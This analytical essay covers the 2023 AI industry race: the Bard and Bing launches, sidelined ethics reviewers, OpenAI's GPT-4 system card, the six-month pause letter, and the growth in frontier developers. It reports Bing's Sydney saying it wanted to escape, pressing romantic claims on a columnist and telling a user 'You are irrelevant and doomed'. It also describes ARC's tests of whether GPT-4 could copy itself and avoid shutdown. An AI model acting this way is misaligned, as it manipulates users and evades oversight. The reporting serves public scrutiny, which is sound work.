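Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told *Time* magazine that AI was powerful enough to need care, and had urged competitors to be more cautious. Yudkowsky had named DeepMind as a laboratory where some leaders would rather coordinate than race. But Google owned DeepMind, and Pichai made the decisions about search, so DeepMind's leaders could sincerely favour restraint and still have no say over how Google responded when a rival threatened its main source of income.

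Meta staff circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster, according to one of six current and former Google and Meta employees interviewed for a report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). This single account suggests that some of the pressure to speed up came from employees.

### Microsoft's bet on search

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*, estimates that Microsoft had invested about $3 billion before announcing a further $10 billion deal in January 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI was in effect lending itself to Microsoft until OpenAI had earned enough to repay the investment and more, although OpenAI's nonprofit board still governed the company.

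Microsoft was planning a chatbot before ChatGPT's success. Its ethicists were writing about the dangers of the planned chatbot before the summer of 2022. That summer, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, previewed OpenAI's newest model, decided that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. ChatGPT probably made Microsoft hurry, and its popularity showed that there was a market. But Microsoft would very likely have put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, in 2023 whatever its rivals did, because it hoped to win customers from Google.

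Microsoft also had much less to lose than Google. Bove gives Google about 93% of the search market and Bing slightly over 3%. A chatbot that made mistakes could damage Google's reputation with most of the people who search the web, while Microsoft could risk annoying some of Bing's few users if others came to try it.

Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on Monday 6 February. It gave access to trusted testers and promised a public release within weeks. The next day Microsoft presented the new Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model more advanced than the one behind ChatGPT. Anyone could try a limited number of queries or join a waiting list, which Microsoft hoped would lead to millions of users. Bass notes that the answers came with citations so that people could check them.

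Nadella told The Verge that he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Yudkowsky later quoted the remark when he called for a shutdown. Nadella was talking about competition in web search, not about AGI, and most people want companies to compete for customers. But he was openly pleased that his product would force a more cautious company to act, and Google had been cautious partly because of the kinds of errors that Bing was about to make.

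Bard had already made its own error in an advertisement that Google posted on Twitter. A user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old, and one of Bard's answers credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had photographed one in 2004, according to Geo News' *Google BARD demo fail*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that Wednesday.

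Investors were punishing Google at least partly for falling behind, although the large fall in its share price also looks like a penalty for carelessness. The investment analyst Dan Ives, whom Bove quotes, said that investors were worried about Google's AI efforts and its search business. Google had warned its employees about reputational risk, and a fall in the share price can make managers check their facts, but it can also make them release the next product sooner. Google opened Bard to some of the public on 21 March, six weeks after the fall.

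### Sydney

Bing's testers soon encountered strange behavior as well as factual errors. In a conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it was in love with him, and it insisted that he was not happily married. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that the newspaper put the story on its front page.

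Microsoft gave its explanation in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*. In chats of fifteen or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to copy the tone of the user's messages. A language model continues the text it is given, so a long, peculiar conversation gives it more peculiar text to continue. Microsoft wrote that most people would not encounter the problem and that 71% of ratings for AI answers were favourable. It added that developing such a product "can't be done solely in the lab".

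Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the same defence to Roose, saying such things would be impossible to discover in a laboratory. Even if so, Microsoft had already tried the chatbot outside one. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on the company's support forum about its chatbot Sydney. According to the post, when Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed."

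Mollman could not independently confirm that the messages were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them. Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing and that it had been testing Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Gupta's post also described the behaviour months before Roose's conversation made it famous, which makes a hoax unlikely. Ben Schmidt, the data analyst who found the post, said Microsoft's service representative seemed to have no idea what was going on.

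Public testing finds problems only if someone who can act on a report reads it. If Gupta's post never reached the people who decided on the February launch, the trial did not serve its purpose. If it did reach them, they launched knowing about a problem that they later said users had to discover.

Microsoft responded quickly once the complaints reached front pages. It cut conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. It soon allowed six, according to Microsoft's release notes, and let users choose between precise, balanced and creative answers. When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing declined to continue. The limit worked by ending conversations before they reached the length at which the trouble usually began. The repair was crude, but it took only days, and Microsoft could apply it to every user at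 once.

A more serious problem with the Indian tests emerged in June 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Roose (2024) that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He said the board learned of this through reports of Bing behaving strangely and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

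Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that Bing had run a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later. The company's admission of what it had just denied is the strongest evidence in the affair, but it does not show whether Gupta's messages came from that model or an older one.

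OpenAI seems to have urged caution. It had advised against the Indian test, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, OpenAI also warned Microsoft against putting the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing too early, but Microsoft went ahead.

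Microsoft and OpenAI were in a much better position to coordinate than any pair of rivals. They shared a financial interest and a model, and Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that they had established the board's processes in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. But the board could not review a trial that nobody had submitted to it, and OpenAI's warnings did not oblige Microsoft to wait. The arrangement might have worked better if the board could have looked for unreported tests and cut off access to the model, and a government inspector would need at least those powers.

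### What the reviewers advised

The New York Times spoke to 15 current and former employees of the two companies for its April investigation, and Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers at Google. Both also saw internal documents. People who talk to reporters about their employer are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy with it, so the documents deserve more weight than the interviews.

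Screenshots from inside Google show that one employee testing Bard shortly before its release called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba diving advice could kill. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Insurance Journal reports that nearly 7,000 people viewed the message and that many agreed.

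The best-known accusation comes from anonymous sources. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that in March two members of Gennai's team finished evaluating Bard's risks and recommended blocking its release. They said that Gennai removed the recommendation and made the risks seem less severe. Bloomberg's sources also said that she had overruled her team. The two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, so Bloomberg's report is weaker confirmation than it appears.

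Gennai disputed part of the account. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the analysis. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on a limited experimental launch with better guardrails and disclaimers. Google added that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

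Gennai also said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers could describe its risks but were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the shortcomings of anything called an experiment. An experimental launch can be a sensible precaution when it keeps the number of users small, but it is a poor reason to exclude the recommendation of people who have studied the risks.

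Some Google employees disagreed with the critics and told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, welcomed the code red because it pushed the company to compete. Engineers had complained that they could hardly get access to Google's best models.

According to Communications Today, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had warned in writing about ten months before Bard's release that the technology behind the company's planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of society. Three people involved in the work said that ethics experts received no answers when they asked what data OpenAI had trained its systems on. Five current and former employees said that Microsoft did not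 apply its responsible AI guidelines consistently.

Microsoft also broke up one of its largest technology ethics teams while it was preparing Bing. Four people familiar with the team said most of its members moved to other groups in October 2022. The few who stayed joined the daily Bing meetings, and in December an executive assured them by email that their work was vital. After the launch, they documented further concerns, including that people might mistake a chatbot that used "I" and emojis for a human. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March.

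Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, answered that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics, that experts across the company had contributed to Bing, and that key people had access to the training data. She said linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate. Both her answer and the complaints could be true, since the ethicists who asked may not have been among the "key people," and Microsoft could employ hundreds of reviewers and still overrule them.

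The most quoted document is an email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, sent in March 2023. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later, and argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes by a matter of weeks. The email is the clearest statement of the reasoning behind the rush, but it is not company policy, and Schillace wrote it after Microsoft had launched the Bing chatbot, so it can't be the reason for that launch.

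Schillace's rule is reasonable for faults that a company can fix later. Microsoft could shorten Bing's conversations within days, and Google could correct a claim about a telescope. The rule fails when the first serious fault is irreversible, as Yudkowsky expects of the first critical try. Someone therefore has to judge beforehand which kind of fault a new model might have. In early 2023 managers at both companies were reducing the influence of the reviewers whose job came closest to making that judgment, although they mostly studied bias, false information and emotional harm rather than loss of control over AI.

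### What changed, and what harm followed

By May 2023 Google had a faster route through review, lower expectations for at least one of its scores, and a label for releasing products it knew were unreliable. It kept the full threshold for child safety and released Bard to a limited group first. Microsoft kept its central office for responsible AI and its joint board with OpenAI, but it had lost the team that advised product leaders and was releasing new products every week. In late May it announced an AI assistant for Windows 11. According to PYMNTS, Pichai wrote in the *Financial Times* the same week that building AI responsibly was "the only race that really matters".

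Neither investigation reports that Bard or Bing physically harmed anyone. The launches visibly led to false answers, some shaken users and a week of losses for Alphabet's shareholders. This supports the managers' bet that they could limit the early releases and fix faults as they appeared. It is weaker evidence about the harms that Microsoft's ethicists had predicted. If chatbots were weakening people's critical thinking or making them emotionally dependent, nobody could have measured it after three months or traced it to a single product.

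The faults also persisted. Google later apologised for inaccurate historical images from its Gemini model, and its AI summaries in search told people to eat glue and rocks, as Goldman recounts. A few more months of testing in early 2023 would probably not have prevented every such error, so it is hard to say how much safety Google gave up by hurrying.

Microsoft gained little of the search market it had set out to win. On 2 October 2023 Nadella testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Asked by a lawyer about his earlier claims for AI in search, he called them "the exuberance of someone who has like 3% share" and who hoped for 3.5%, according to Axios' *Microsoft CEO decries "vicious cycle" of Google search dominance* (2023). He now feared that AI would strengthen Google's position. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023)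 confirms that Bing had not gained market share, but points out that Nadella had a reason to say so in court. Microsoft wanted the government to win, and the government's case depended on Google being too entrenched to dislodge.

Nadella was admitting that he had expected too much from Bing, not that Microsoft had released it too early. The two companies had loosened their reviews to compete over search, but market shares hardly changed. Google's managers could not have foreseen this in December 2022, when ChatGPT looked like the first serious threat to their business in decades.

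By December 2025 the positions had reversed. Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI that month, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model. Goldman reports that he moved resources to improving ChatGPT, postponed advertising and other projects, and promised staff that a new model would come the following week.

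## GPT-4 and the request for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, in mid-March 2023, a week before Google opened Bard to the public. OpenAI's accompanying system card listed the race between laboratories among the risks. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

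### The advice OpenAI asked for

In a short passage of its *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI wrote that it was particularly concerned about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", the spread of bad norms, and a shorter wait for more powerful AI. It called all of this "acceleration risk", and gave it as one reason for having spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch. (An earlier version of the passage had eight months. Elsewhere in the card OpenAI dated its preparations from early August 2022, a little over seven months before the release.)

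Those months were only partly a sacrifice, because OpenAI spent much of the time training GPT-4 on people's ratings of its answers, which made the model both safer and easier to sell. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with forbidden requests, and people preferred its answers in 70% of comparisons. A company that cared only about revenue would have done much of this work anyway. Some members of the public were also using GPT-4 through Bing before OpenAI had finished preparing it.

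OpenAI also recruited forecasters to study acceleration risk. It chose them for their records in forecasting competitions and did not require expertise in AI. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as different timing, publicity or ways of selling access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, of which OpenAI named two: waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

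OpenAI launched GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers in March, without waiting another six months. By the end of the month it had also released plug-ins that let the model use other companies' software and interact more directly with the internet, as Platformer reported in *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. OpenAI explained in the GPT-4 system card that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet when a product offers new abilities that anyone can use, which is a fair point after the quiet launch of ChatGPT. It gave no reason for rejecting the delay.

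OpenAI may have had a decent reason not to wait. If a six-month delay would have slowed rivals by a week, few companies would have accepted it. OpenAI also warned that its approach to such forecasts was still experimental. But it published neither the indicators nor the forecasters' probabilities, and no one else was in a position to do so, which leaves outsiders unable to judge the decision.

The card contains another reason for waiting, unrelated to rivals. OpenAI had given early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In preliminary tests it could not. But ARC had not worked with the final version and had not been able to fine-tune the model, or train it further for the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC needed to do both before anyone could reliably judge the launch version, but it released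 GPT-4 without waiting for either. The risk was probably small, given how badly the earlier versions had done, but the same practice would be much riskier with a model that had come close to succeeding.

If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI released GPT-4 in the month it had considered before it heard of Anthropic's chatbot, so neither fear of rivals nor the forecasters' advice appears to have changed the date much. With ChatGPT, by contrast, the race does seem to have forced OpenAI to act.

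### What the letter asked for

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in consultation with outsiders, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. The letter described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. It called on all of them to immediately stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that if companies could not arrange one quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

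The request was narrower than much of the commentary suggested. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing models, and laboratories behind OpenAI could keep training until they caught up. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols were supposed to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that nobody in 2023 knew how to meet for a large language model. Governments would meanwhile set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, and make developers liable for harm.

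The signatories also quoted *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. The signatories replied, "That point is now." But OpenAI had never defined that point, so it could continue training without contradicting itself.

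More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, when the letter became news. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) lists technologists and founders of companies outside AI, such as Pinterest, alongside Bengio and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Researchers at DeepMind also signed, according to the Reuters report in TechCentral (2023). Two days later the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, and its total has since reached 31,810. These counts are slightly uncertain because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. The institute says it has since checked the names at the top of the list.

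The chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic did not sign. Nor did Yudkowsky, who thought the letter asked for too little.

### How the laboratories answered

Sundar Pichai of Google discussed the request in a podcast interview published on 31 March. When the hosts asked why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to stop, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" (Fortune, 2023). He saw no effective way to pause without governments. He called the situation "sort of a collective action problem", but did not say that Google would stop if OpenAI did.

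A spokesperson for Anthropic was noncommittal, telling Kahn that it was helpful for people to be debating different ways to make AI safer and pointing him to an existing company blog post. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had not commented when Kahn's article came out. Aidan Gomez, who ran Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, later called the proposal "not plausibly implementable" and thought it absurd to spend so much time debating human extinction.

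On 5 April, OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), a general statement that did not mention the letter. OpenAI repeated that it had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 and added that future models might need longer. For that reason, the company wrote, policymakers and developers would have to make sure AI was governed effectively worldwide, "so no one cuts corners to get ahead".

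Sam Altman answered the letter at an MIT event in mid-April, saying it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as saying. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he added that OpenAI was doing other work on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter did not cover. He had a point, since plug-ins can make an existing model more dangerous without a new training run.

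If Altman was telling the truth, OpenAI was already doing most of what the signatories had asked, at least for the moment. The letter can't be credited with this, because an OpenAI spokesperson had already said at the end of March that the company was not training GPT-5. "Some time" was also less definite than six months, and nobody outside the company could check his claim. But if it was true, Altman could have promised to pause on the condition that others did the same, with very little change to his plans, and he chose not to.

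No training run is known to have stopped because of the letter. Laboratories kept their training schedules secret, so one could conceivably have delayed a run without telling anyone, but that would not have satisfied the signatories, who wanted a pause that rivals could see. The pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026 followed incidents with its own models.

Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, told a conference in France that June, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). He had wanted to put his opinion on the record. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

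### Whether a pause would have helped

The most common objection was that careful developers would stop while careless ones, by which critics usually meant Chinese developers, would carry on. Fortune (2023) reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said a six-month pause "will simply benefit China". Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI and left Google in 2023 to warn about them, also thought that research stopped in America would happen in China.

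The institute answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause concerned only the largest training runs, that nobody wins by building a system they can't control, and that six months is too short for others to catch up. The last claim is plausible, but the institute conceded in the same document that the government measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". If everybody resumed training after six months, most of that work would be unfinished. If they extended the pause, the worry about China would be stronger.

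OpenAI's own research also weakens the objection somewhat. For the GPT-4 system card, the company studied how the model might affect international stability and found that the most likely effect was greater demand for competing products in other countries. A pause might let foreign laboratories narrow the gap, but an impressive launch also helps them by bringing them customers and, presumably, investors. Schmidt left out this effect when he compared a pause with a race in which America simply stays ahead.

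Other critics thought a pause would be impossible to police. Kahn noted that the letter neither defined a "more powerful" model nor gave a method of verification. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, argued that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that letting them halt technologies they don't understand would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent.

The institute replied that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for how powerful a model is, so a pause could apply above some threshold of computation, and that very few organisations could cross one. This is a reasonable way to define the pause, but verifying it is harder. An inspector has to know what a data centre full of chips is doing, and in March 2023 no inspectorate existed. A company would have had to trust its rivals' claims that they were complying, at least during the first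 six months. The question reached policymakers fairly quickly. Members of the European Parliament responded to the letter, and on 27 April Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took part in a public discussion on how governments could make a pause work, which the German think tank SNV published as *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?*.

A more technical objection was that factories would keep making chips during a pause and engineers would keep installing them. When training resumed, developers could jump to a much larger model without having learned from the sizes in between. OpenAI had a related reason for releasing models steadily. It wanted people to adapt while the stakes were low, and it thought a slower transition to very powerful AI would be easier to make safe.

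How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts. If, for illustration, the computing power available for the largest training run doubled every six months, developers would skip one doubling after a six-month pause, which is little cause for alarm. After a five-year pause they would skip ten, and the next model could use about a thousand times as much computation as the last. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long halt that lets chip production continue than against the letter's six-month pause. This fits Yudkowsky's view that hardware and software would both have to stop. A pause could also end gradually, with a limit on how fast developers scale up. OpenAI had itself suggested such a limit.

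The essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a preference for gradual progress doesn't justify speed either, because full-speed research is an odd way to let society get used to each model. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT.

Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that the letter also divided people who already distrusted the AI companies. Emily Bender, a linguist whose 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru appears first in the letter's references, complained that the letter fed the hype about AI. In her view, the dangers had always been concentrated power, discrimination, and damage to the environment and to public information, not "too powerful" AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. The institute replied that it took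 present harms seriously too and that people could work on both. That is true, but some of the campaign's most likely allies had objected on the first day.

### Whether the letter was a fair test

As a precedent, the institute cited the 1970s halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, which biologists called before a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on rules. Those biologists were stopping their own experiments. Most signatories of the 2023 letter had no large model to stop training, and even Stability AI and Conjecture probably could not have trained something beyond GPT-4 within six months. Because they gave up little by signing, the letter was a weak signal by the standard of CSET's paper on costly signals, which compared OpenAI with Anthropic. It did little to show a rival that anyone would sacrifice anything to slow down. A laboratory would have given its competitors much stronger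 evidence by letting outsiders account for how it used its chips, one of CSET's examples of a costly commitment.

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates what could and couldn't be learned from the letter. Suppose a laboratory values a pause by everyone at 3, a race at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If it values continuing while the others pause at only 2, it prefers a general pause, and it should stop whenever it thinks the others are more likely than not to stop. If it values continuing alone at 4, because it badly wants the lead, it should continue whatever it expects the others to do. The first kind of laboratory needs only assurance that its rivals will pause, while the second would have to be forced to.

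The institute believed that the laboratories privately wanted a pause but felt unable to take one alone. Pichai's question about what the others would do fits that belief, but a chief executive with no intention of stopping might also have asked it. In March 2023 a laboratory that wanted a pause would have behaved the same way as one that did not, because nobody had given either any reason to expect others to stop. Even Musk did not expect it.

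A conditional pledge would have better tested whether the laboratories were willing to coordinate. Google, for example, could have offered to stop training above GPT-4's level once OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the same promise and agreed on a way to check it. A company that only wanted assurance that its rivals would stop too would have risked almost nothing by making this offer. The institute could have drafted such a pledge and asked each company to sign it, but it published a general appeal to "all AI labs" instead. The letter's failure is therefore weak evidence that the laboratories would have refused a serious agreement.

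The companies' failure to agree to a pause is still some evidence that they were not eager to coordinate. They could have drafted a pledge themselves, and the pause would have disrupted their work about as little as any pause could, since OpenAI said it had no successor in training and its rivals could have kept working up to GPT-4's level. There may be innocent explanations. Lawyers might have worried about competitors agreeing to limit their products, and managers might have feared that "at least 6 months" would become years. But companies eager to coordinate would probably have made some kind of counter-offer, and these companies instead said that it was a matter for governments.

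OpenAI had made a conditional promise long before, which it quoted in a footnote to the passage on acceleration. Under its Charter, if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details left to "case-by-case agreements". The promise did not apply in the spring of 2023 because OpenAI was ahead.

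## The growing number of frontier laboratories

When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in March 2023, it could argue that very few organisations were able to train a model more powerful than GPT-4, but others were already trying to. Over the rest of the year, start-ups raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build large language models, and one raised more than a billion. Chinese companies released several models of their own.

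### Who entered and why

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February. To help researchers who could not afford to train large models, it gave approved applicants the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Anyone with a model's weights can run it and train it further without asking its maker. By mid-March, researchers at Stanford had turned the smallest LLaMA model into a passable chatbot for less than $600.

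The leak showed that one person could undo a developer's controls on access within days, but it did not give anyone a frontier model. The largest LLaMA has 65 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. That took about 5.5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, nearly forty times as many. Yudkowsky had expected AI to reach hobbyists after Facebook's researchers, and LLaMA reached them almost at once. Meta responded by widening access further, letting companies as well as researchers use the next version, Llama 2, in July.

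Three French researchers, two of whom had worked on LLaMA at Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023. They promised openly available models from a European company and raised €105 million in June, before they had a product. They released their first model in September.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in California in 2022 with two partners to give everyone a personal AI assistant. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips. In November it reported training its second model with 10²⁵ operations, about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

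Elon Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date of the pause letter he signed. When he announced the company in July, he said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. He had complained that OpenAI and Google were training their chatbots to be politically correct, and he argued that an AI curious about the universe would want to preserve people because they are interesting. By December, xAI was seeking $1 billion from investors.

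The letter would have let developers behind OpenAI keep training until they caught up, so founding xAI did not strictly contradict it. But Musk's company went past GPT-4's level. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, with about 22 times the computation used for GPT-4. In June 2025, Epoch's estimates for other models were all lower.

In China, Baidu, which runs the country's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, admitted that the chatbot was imperfect and said the company was presenting it because the market demanded it. Alibaba and SenseTime presented chatbots in April. That month Wang Xiaochuan, who had run another search company, founded Baichuan with $50 million, hoping to build a Chinese OpenAI. Baichuan released its first model in June. In November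 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, released Yi-34B, which was trained with about 3% of the computation used to train GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so these companies did not have to compete with it for their large home market.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic also wanted far more money than the $704 million it had raised in its first two rounds. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarised an April 2023 report by the news site TechCrunch, which had obtained an Anthropic fundraising document. The company hoped to raise $5 billion over the next two years and planned a model called "Claude-next" that would cost a billion dollars and be ten times as powerful as current models. It told investors that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far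 ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Start-ups exaggerate when raising money, and this claim gave investors a reason to pay immediately. But a company that believed the claim would also have a strong reason to race, since falling behind for two years would mean losing for good. Anthropic had published its worries about races only a month earlier.

Anthropic expected training Claude-next to take about 10²⁵ operations. If Epoch's estimate is right, OpenAI had already used twice as many for GPT-4. Anthropic may have planned to use its chips more efficiently, or it may not have known GPT-4's size, which OpenAI kept secret. Companies that have to guess a rival's position can easily race harder or less hard than the real gap justifies.

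The pitch also contradicted Yudkowsky's June 2022 prediction that five other actors would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first actor gaining that ability.

### Counting the developers that matched GPT-4

GPT-4 could not destroy the world, so its spread is only limited evidence of how fast competitors would copy the kind of system Yudkowsky described, which could. OpenAI sold GPT-4 openly, which showed competitors that such a model was possible and that customers would pay for it. A laboratory with a lethal system might keep it secret or use it to stop its rivals, as Yudkowsky wanted an aligned AI to do, and a government might seize it. Any of these would slow the followers. But spies would try harder to steal such a system, and rivals might have strong AI of their own to speed up their research.

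In June 2025 Epoch AI announced that developers had trained over 30 models at GPT-4's scale, which it defined as more than 10²⁵ operations. According to its *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. Epoch's list contains 33 models from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the models.

Eleven of those developers are not OpenAI, and ten of the eleven released their models within two years of GPT-4's release. The other, Huawei, released its model in April 2025, a month after that period ended. Epoch's threshold is only about half the computation used for GPT-4. If the threshold were raised to GPT-4's level, seven developers besides OpenAI would meet it: Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu, a Chinese company. Several of the computation figures are rough, since Epoch AI often has to infer them from test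 scores, and it found that such inferences are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Computation is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Counting laboratories by computation leaves out DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023 with a hedge fund's money. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about a sixth as much computation as the original GPT-4 but scores higher on Epoch AI's combined index of test results, at 133 to GPT-4's 126.

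Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, counted the organisations with models ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By 31 December 2024, 18 organisations had 70 such models between them, so 17 organisations other than OpenAI had passed GPT-4 within 21 months of its release. This count is generous because visitors vote for answers they like, which may not come from the more capable model, and because some of the organisations, such as Princeton University, had only trained another developer's published model a little further.

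The starting date is debatable too. Yudkowsky's two years begin when the leader has the capability, and by early August 2022 OpenAI was already preparing GPT-4 for release. Counting from then moves the deadline to August 2024, by which time Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu had released models on Epoch's list.

Yudkowsky's number was therefore right for GPT-4 on every reasonable count, and if anything too low. There is also some support for his prediction that weaker and weaker actors would become capable. In December 2024 Willison ran a model that he judged to be in GPT-4's class on a laptop he had owned since early 2023. He could do so only because Meta had trained the model at great expense and published the weights, but people who want to misuse a dangerous model don't need to have trained it either.

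The followers arrived unevenly. According to Willison, Google was the first to pass GPT-4, in February 2024, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) likewise puts GPT-4's lead at roughly a year. An agreement not to go beyond GPT-4 would therefore have needed only OpenAI and a few companies close behind it for most of 2023, but about a dozen companies a year later.

### How far behind the others are

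No company has since pulled too far ahead for its competitors to catch up. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

Anthropic's prediction may still come true for a group of companies. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In Epoch's data for late May 2026, OpenAI (159), Google (157), Anthropic (156) and Meta (155) had the highest scores, followed by the Chinese companies Moonshot (152), Alibaba and Zhipu (about 150 each). Newcomer, a publication about start-ups, also puts xAI among the leaders. It says Mistral and Cohere are persevering as the national champions of Europe and Canada.

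Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights as Meta did with Llama 2, matter most to the question of control. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

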